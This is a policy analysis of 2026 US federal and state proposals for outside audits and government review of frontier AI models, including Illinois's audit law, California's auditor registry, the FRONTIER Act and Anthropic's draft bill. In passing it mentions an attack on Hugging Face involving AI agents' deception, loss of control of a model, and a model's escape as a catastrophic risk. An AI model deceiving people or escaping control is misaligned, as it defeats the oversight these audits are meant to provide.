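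President Trump rejected calls for regulation. WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026) quotes him asking when the leaders of an industry had ever sought rules that could "drive them into oblivion and bankruptcy". He also called the claim that AI will take over and destroy the world a "hoax". Mike Johnson, the Republican Speaker of the House, said Congress could not rush AI legislation. Stigler would have answered Trump that established firms often want rules their smaller rivals cannot afford. That gives Congress a reason to watch where a bill sets its threshold, but it does not show that voluntary review works.

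On 29 September Trump signed an accord with the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI, Google, Meta and Nvidia. AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) describes the accord as voluntary and focused mainly on measures such as safety assessments by internal and external auditors, though the accord did not rule out later regulation. Trump has encouraged what he calls "self-policing".

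The arguments for a voluntary scheme have some merit. Companies have already let CAISI test many of their models, officials can revise a voluntary scheme faster than Congress can amend a statute, and Trump regards the industry as critical to competition with other countries. Gottheimer's bill could add 60 days or more to a launch. But an auditor who needs a company's permission has the same reasons for caution as METR's staff had at OpenAI, and a company whose model has serious problems has the strongest reason to leave the scheme.

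The administration has not always relied on consent. *June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and Lennett, 2026) reports that in June the administration imposed export controls that forced Anthropic to withdraw public access to its Mythos 5 and Fable 5 models, and asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to vetted partners. Members of both parties demanded to know the legal basis for the controls, and a legal technology company sued. The Commerce Department lifted the controls at the end of the month but reserved the right to reconsider. A developer might prefer a review with a fixed limit and a written procedure to controls like these.

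### After the midterm elections

Democrats won both chambers of Congress in November and will take control in January 2027. By 1 December they held at least 259 House seats to the Republicans' 173, and 56 Senate seats to 44 (Lau, Frame and colleagues, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, 2026). Most bills need 60 Senate votes to end debate, so a review bill would need at least four Republicans even if every Democrat supported it. Overriding a presidential veto takes two-thirds of each chamber. With all members voting, that would require 31 more votes than the Democrats' 259 in the House and 11 more than their 56 in the Senate.

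On 4 December AP reported that there was no clear consensus on which ideas should go into a final bill and that lawmakers were still divided over whether to override state laws. Owen Daniels of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology suggested that Democrats might do well to align their proposals with the legislative framework that the White House published in March. That framework covers issues such as children's safety, electricity prices and intellectual property, so a compromise built on it could pass without requiring any review of models.

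Members also disagreed about which committee should handle AI. Hakeem Jeffries, who is set to become Speaker, had not ruled out a special House panel, but some incoming committee leaders lobbied to keep their jurisdiction. The outcome could decide who receives secret test results. A new House AI Safety and Innovation Caucus, with more than two dozen members, plans to look into AI incidents through its members' contacts in industry and the intelligence agencies. A caucus has no power to demand documents, so it would depend on those contacts for information, as METR depends on developers.

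The change of control will help some proposals more than others. Cantwell could become chair of the Commerce Committee and Warner of the intelligence committee, while Thune and Cruz will lose the posts from which they led the Senate talks. The American AI Security Act, S. 2938 and the FRONTIER Act will all lapse if Congress has not passed them when its term ends on 3 January, as Mitt Romney's 2024 bill did two years earlier. Their sponsors would then have to reintroduce them, and committees would have to start again. The plans from Cantwell and the Senate negotiators never became bills, so their proponents still have to write and introduce them. Crowell & Moring thought the outgoing Congress might still restrict exports of AI chips, but expected the new one to take up the safety of frontier models.

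## Mandatory audits by private evaluators

Most of the federal bills would have government staff examine models, but Illinois will make developers hire private auditors. On 6 July 2026 Governor JB Pritzker signed the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act (SB 315), which requires annual independent audits of the largest developers from 2028. According to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026), it is the third state law on large AI developers, after California's and New York's, and goes significantly further than those two by requiring audits.

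Unlike METR, an auditor under this law has a legal right to see the company's documents. No government employs the auditor or can order it to stop publishing. But the company being audited chooses the auditor, pays it and can replace it the following year.

### What Illinois requires

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires audits of companies that have trained, or begun to train, a model with more than 10^26 operations and that, together with their affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. A start-up that spends billions on training but has only $400 million in revenue would therefore not have to be audited.

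From 2028 each of these companies must publish and follow a "frontier AI framework", its own plan for assessing and limiting catastrophic risks. The act defines these as risks that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The auditor assesses the company's internal controls and reports whether the company has substantially complied with its framework and with the act's rules on publication and honest statements. The auditor does not have to test the model or judge whether the framework would work. Because the state can fine a company for breaking its own framework, companies have a reason to promise little, which also makes the audit easy to pass.

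The auditor may see "all materials reasonably necessary" for its work, including unredacted versions of everything the company publishes under the act. That should cover test records and internal logs, but the act does not mention interviewing employees or using the company's systems directly. The company may forbid the auditor to copy documents or take notes, and may require it to read them on the company's premises, as Senate staff read the CIA's files at a CIA facility.

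No official approves the company's choice of auditor. The auditor must have demonstrated competence, including experience employing or contracting specialists in the safety of frontier models. Neither party may have a financial interest in the other, and the company may not make the fee depend on the result. The act does not limit how long a company can keep the same auditor, or stop an auditor's staff from joining the company soon after the audit. It is also unclear whether a separate consulting contract would count as a financial interest.

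The auditor delivers its report to the company. Within 30 days the company must publish a summary and a redacted copy, and send the redacted copy to the state's attorney general and emergency management agency. It may redact whatever is necessary to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws, and must explain the redactions as far as those concerns allow. This is a real improvement on S. 2938, under which the public would learn nothing. However, if state officials ask for the report, the act entitles them only to a version with the same kinds of redaction, so they may be unable to tell whether a redaction protects a trade secret or hides something embarrassing to the company. Another clause exempts unredacted copies in the state's possession from public records requests, which suggests that legislators expected officials to obtain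 some.

The emergency management agency can fine a company $1,000 a day for failing to file a yearly statement of its ownership and contacts or to correct false information in it. Only the attorney general can sue over a missing audit or an unpublished report, and the penalty is up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. On the $70 billion revenue estimate used for S. 2938, OpenAI takes in $1 million about every seven and a half minutes. The fine might be less than the price of a thorough audit, since the six-day inquiry into OpenAI's agents used about $400,000 of computing alone. The act penalises a company for having no audit but not separately for withholding documents from its auditor, though a court might decide that an audit without those documents does not count. A company with large customers would probably rather have the audit than explain its absence,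 but the fine adds little to that incentive.

### California's approved auditors

Governor Gavin Newsom signed two bills on auditors on 9 September 2026. Neither requires an AI developer to hire one.

*SB 813* (GovBuddy, 2026) requires a state agency to set the criteria for "independent verification organizations" by January 2028. Auditors can apply for this designation by showing that they can assess the risks of an AI system, have enough technical staff and can manage conflicts of interest. The developer may pay them at market rates as long as the fee does not depend on the result. The agency must plan how to suspend or remove a designated auditor, for instance for misrepresentations in its audit reports. Each year the auditor must report to the agency and the legislature on its methods and any relevant changes in its funding, but it does not have to publish its findings about a developer.

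SB 813 expressly does not require anyone to engage such an organisation before releasing a model. A developer might still do so, because in a lawsuit over harm caused by its system, the court must treat an audit to a recognised standard as relevant but not conclusive evidence. That gives developers a reason to want a state-designated auditor, and perhaps a lenient one.

The second law, printed in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), creates a public registry of AI auditors. From January 2029, only registered auditors may sell audits that companies need in order to comply with California law. The public can report an auditor's misconduct to the state, which can remove the auditor from the registry.

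AB 1405 has more detailed independence rules than Illinois law does. Auditors may not review systems they helped design, or assign anyone who worked for the company in the previous 12 months and had material responsibility there for the subject of the audit. Their reports must list gaps in the access they received. But the report goes to the audited company, and the law does not require anyone to publish it. Earlier versions would have barred an auditor from taking a job with the company for 12 months after the audit. The final law bars individuals from seeking or accepting such a job only while they are working on the audit. Licensed accountants are exempt from the law's independence rules if they comply with their profession's standards.

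The registry could have few compulsory audits to regulate, because California's existing law on frontier models requires none like those in Illinois. Justine Gluck of the Future of Privacy Forum, a think tank, told MLex (2026) that she expected 2027 to be "the year of the AI audit". On that view, California has established the auditing profession before creating demand for its services, which will come later.

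### Two federal versions

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, took the idea to Congress with the FRONTIER Act, which Obernolte introduced on 23 July 2026. According to the Washington Examiner's *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*, the act turns one part of an earlier, broader draft into legislative text. Crowell & Moring counted 11 co-sponsors by mid-November. Anthropic privately circulated its own draft bill among members of Congress in the autumn.

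| | Who must have an outside review | What the reviewer examines | Who approves the reviewer | Who receives the report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois | Developers with revenue above $500 million a year | Compliance with the company's own framework and the act's related rules | Nobody | The company, which publishes a redacted copy |
| California | Nobody, under these two laws | Risks, or compliance with state law | A state agency | The audited company, under AB 1405 |
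| FRONTIER Act, large developers | Revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion of AI spending over three years | Compliance with the company's own framework | Nobody | The company, which publishes a redacted copy |
| FRONTIER Act, very large developers | Revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion of AI spending over three years | Whether the framework and safeguards are adequate | The Commerce Department | The department and the company, at the same time |
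| Anthropic's draft | The largest developers | The developer and its models | The Commerce Department, through registration | The department, for imminent risks |

The audit of large developers in the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) closely resembles the one in Illinois, but it expressly gives the auditor access to staff and systems as well as documents. Very large developers would also have to retain a federally licensed organisation to examine their internal use of models as well as their releases, and to report at least every six months. A senior member of the organisation would have to certify that the report omitted nothing material. Any restrictions on the organisation's access would have to be narrow, and the report would have to describe significant ones.

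These reviewers would have to decide whether safeguards were "adequate", which the bill defines as ensuring that a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. Under that test, a reviewer optimistic about AI's contribution to medicine could accept a lot of risk. The department could set minimum requirements for assessments, which might narrow the range of conclusions reviewers could reach.

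Both proposals contain a 72-hour reporting rule, but they apply it to different people. Under the FRONTIER Act, as in Illinois, the developer must report a serious incident within 72 hours of having good reason to believe one has occurred. The FRONTIER Act counts any loss of control, while Illinois counts one only if it causes death or injury, so the attack on Hugging Face might not have qualified in Illinois unless the agents' deception brought it under another part of the definition.

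Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), a law firm's summary, reports that Anthropic's draft would require evaluators to tell the Commerce Department within 72 hours of any "imminent enumerated risk". The company would have no chance to edit the message first. But the duty may rarely apply. If the phrase means the same as the draft's test for stopping a model, it covers only a near-term risk of mass casualties or more than $1 billion in damage from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model's escape. An evaluator who found weak monitoring or a misleading safety report would use the ordinary process.

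The proposals also differ on what the government could do next. The FRONTIER Act would let the Commerce Secretary issue an emergency order against a model. According to PolicyRisk's bill tracker, *HR 9925*, a provisional order would last about 45 days and a final one up to 90, and the secretary could renew the final order. Under Anthropic's draft, the department would have to ask a federal judge in Washington to halt the model, and no other federal agency could suspend it.

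The FRONTIER Act and Anthropic's draft would both override some state law. PolicyRisk's summary says that the FRONTIER Act would stop states from creating new obligations for developers on risk disclosure, outside audits and incident reports, but would leave them free to protect children and regulate how people use AI. Baker Botts lists the same three subjects for Anthropic's draft. The Office of Congressman Jay Obernolte says the override would avoid a patchwork of state rules, which is a fair concern for a company that might otherwise need several slightly different audits. ARI's *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* objects to the loss of state safeguards and points out that the bill gives whistleblowers no route to report violations. The Illinois act protects employees who tell the state about dangers.

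The override could leave some companies with no audit. For example, a developer with $600 million in yearly revenue and $800 million of AI spending over three years must be audited under Illinois law but would fall outside both tiers of the FRONTIER Act. The Illinois act already offers a milder solution by letting a company comply by following a federal law that is at least as strict on audits and incident reports.

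### Developers writing their own rules

Developers have helped shape most of these rules. Anthropic wrote a federal bill that would bind it and endorsed SB 53, California's 2025 law on frontier models. According to MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight*, the California, New York and Illinois laws share nearly identical definitions and enforcement mechanisms, and OpenAI has endorsed them as the basis of a national standard. Khan describes how OpenAI's June blueprint would do this through "reverse federalism", in which Congress would copy what the states had enacted or were considering. California's SB 813 requires the agency to convene working groups that include engineers from competing AI companies.

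Under Stigler's theory, one would look for rules that keep out smaller rivals. These proposals mostly do the opposite, since they exempt small developers and place the heaviest duties on the largest. The sponsors' expertise also matters, because legislators who had never seen a safety framework would struggle to say what an audit should examine.

Other details favour the companies. Under Anthropic's draft, the Commerce Department would have had to persuade a judge before making the company withdraw two models in June. Judicial review is a sensible protection against an arbitrary government, and an AI company that had never received such an order might well propose it too, but Anthropic had just lost access to its customers for weeks and so had a clear interest in the clause. On state law, The Next Web's *Anthropic wants governments to have the power to block dangerous AI deployments* quotes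 the company's June position that Congress should override the states only with a federal law "at least as strong" as its own framework, a minimum that the company itself defined.

Carpenter and Moss would ask for evidence that the companies had moved the law away from the public interest. That is easier to investigate here than with the White House's unpublished framework, because anyone can compare successive versions of a public bill. The versions of AB 1405 show that it lost its 12-month waiting period, but not who asked for the change.

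### When the audited company is the client

A ban on fees that depend on the result stops a company from paying extra for a clean report, but the company can still hire a different auditor after a bad one. With the numbers from the first section's model, losing a client worth 10 a year costs the auditor 90, so a 30 per cent chance of losing the client has an expected cost of 27.

The market for these audits makes it worse. Suppose an auditor has six clients, each worth 10 a year, and that a harsh report on one also carries a 5 per cent chance of losing each of the other five, who may prefer someone easier to work with. The expected loss is now

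27 + 5 × 0.05 × 90 = 49.5.

A licence can give the auditor a reason to report problems. Under the FRONTIER Act, the department would have to revoke an organisation's licence if models it had approved lacked adequate safeguards, unless the organisation had identified the problem and recommended a suitable repair. Losing the licence would cost the auditor all six clients, or 6 × 90 = 540. If the auditor thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that its silence will be discovered and cost it the licence, silence has an expected cost of 54, slightly more than candour. At 5 per cent, the expected cost is 27, and the auditor keeps quiet. The deterrent therefore depends heavily on whether anyone checks the auditor's work.

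*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes a two-year experiment with 473 industrial plants in the Indian state of Gujarat, run with the state regulator. The plants had to submit yearly pollution audits to the regulator, and each plant chose and paid its own auditor. About half the plants kept this system. For the others, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund, and sent independent engineers to repeat a random sample of their measurements. In the second year, they also tied the auditors' pay to the accuracy of their readings.

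Under the old system, auditors reported that only 7 per cent of plants exceeded the limit for particulates in the air, but the repeat measurements showed that 59 per cent did. Many of the auditors' readings fell just below the limit. Auditors under the new system were 80 per cent less likely to report falsely that a plant complied. Audit firms that worked under both systems at once reported more truthfully when the plant did not choose and pay them, so it is hard to blame the false reports on a few dishonest firms. Plants under the new system also cut their pollution by about 0.21 standard deviations, a modest reduction that came mostly from the dirtiest plants.

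The experiment changed several things together, so it cannot show whether random assignment would have been enough without central payment or repeat measurements. Illinois adopted none of these three measures. Its ban on result-based fees is a much weaker version of central payment, and its audits have no equivalent of the repeat measurements.

The Gujarat result does not carry over fully to AI. Another engineer can remeasure a smokestack's emissions and check them against the regulator's limit, but whether a developer has "substantially complied" with its framework is a judgement on which a second auditor might honestly disagree. Gujarat also had hundreds of plants and many auditors to match at random. With perhaps six developers and three qualified auditors, random assignment would keep sending the same auditors back to the same companies, and some might have recently worked for a rival.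 Well-known AI auditors also have more to lose from a scandal than a small environmental laboratory. I expect the conflict of interest in AI audits to produce gentler wording and narrower questions more often than invented numbers, so its effects would be harder to detect.

Two parts of the Gujarat system would still transfer fairly easily. The first is central payment. Illinois already charges large developers a share of the cost of administering its act, so the state could collect audit fees the same way and pay the auditors itself. A developer could not then use the fee to reward or punish an auditor, and the state could choose the auditor too. The second is checking a sample. The state could have another team repeat part of an audit, such as confirming from the logs that the company ran the tests it promised in its framework. That is a factual question, which the team could check much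 as the engineers in Gujarat checked a chimney.

### Salaries and clearances

The best argument for private auditors is that they can pay for skills that governments cannot. Unlike CAISI, a private firm can charge developers enough to compete for their engineers. It can also hire without civil service rules and change its methods faster than a legislature can amend a law. Daniel King of the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, supports the FRONTIER Act partly for this reason, since the Act licenses organisations to make the assessment and leaves detailed technical standards out of the statute.

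High salaries also make auditors more dependent on the developers they audit. A firm that matches AI companies' salaries must earn its money from AI companies, unless the state collects the fees. METR, whose staff now have employee-like access at Anthropic, accepts no payment for its risk assessments, but donors would struggle to fund an industry of such auditors. People who can earn those salaries have often worked for the developers, so the cultural capture that Kwak describes would remain even if somebody else paid them.

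The main objection is that private auditors normally lack security clearances. Judging whether a model could help design a nuclear or biological weapon may require comparing its answers with classified knowledge, and the White House has classified its standard tests of cyber capabilities. Gottheimer used this argument to support having the NSA review models. Illinois cannot grant federal clearances, but Congress could let the auditors of very large developers apply for them. The FRONTIER Act would also let a licensed organisation subcontract part of its work to specialists, who might already hold clearances. The executive branch would still choose who received clearances.

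Auditors can do much of their work without a security clearance, such as checking whether a company ran the tests it promised, secured its model weights, or ignored its own staff's warnings. The Illinois compliance audit consists almost entirely of such checks. Determining what a model can do in the hands of a weapons expert is harder and would still need cleared testers, whom the Illinois act does not provide.
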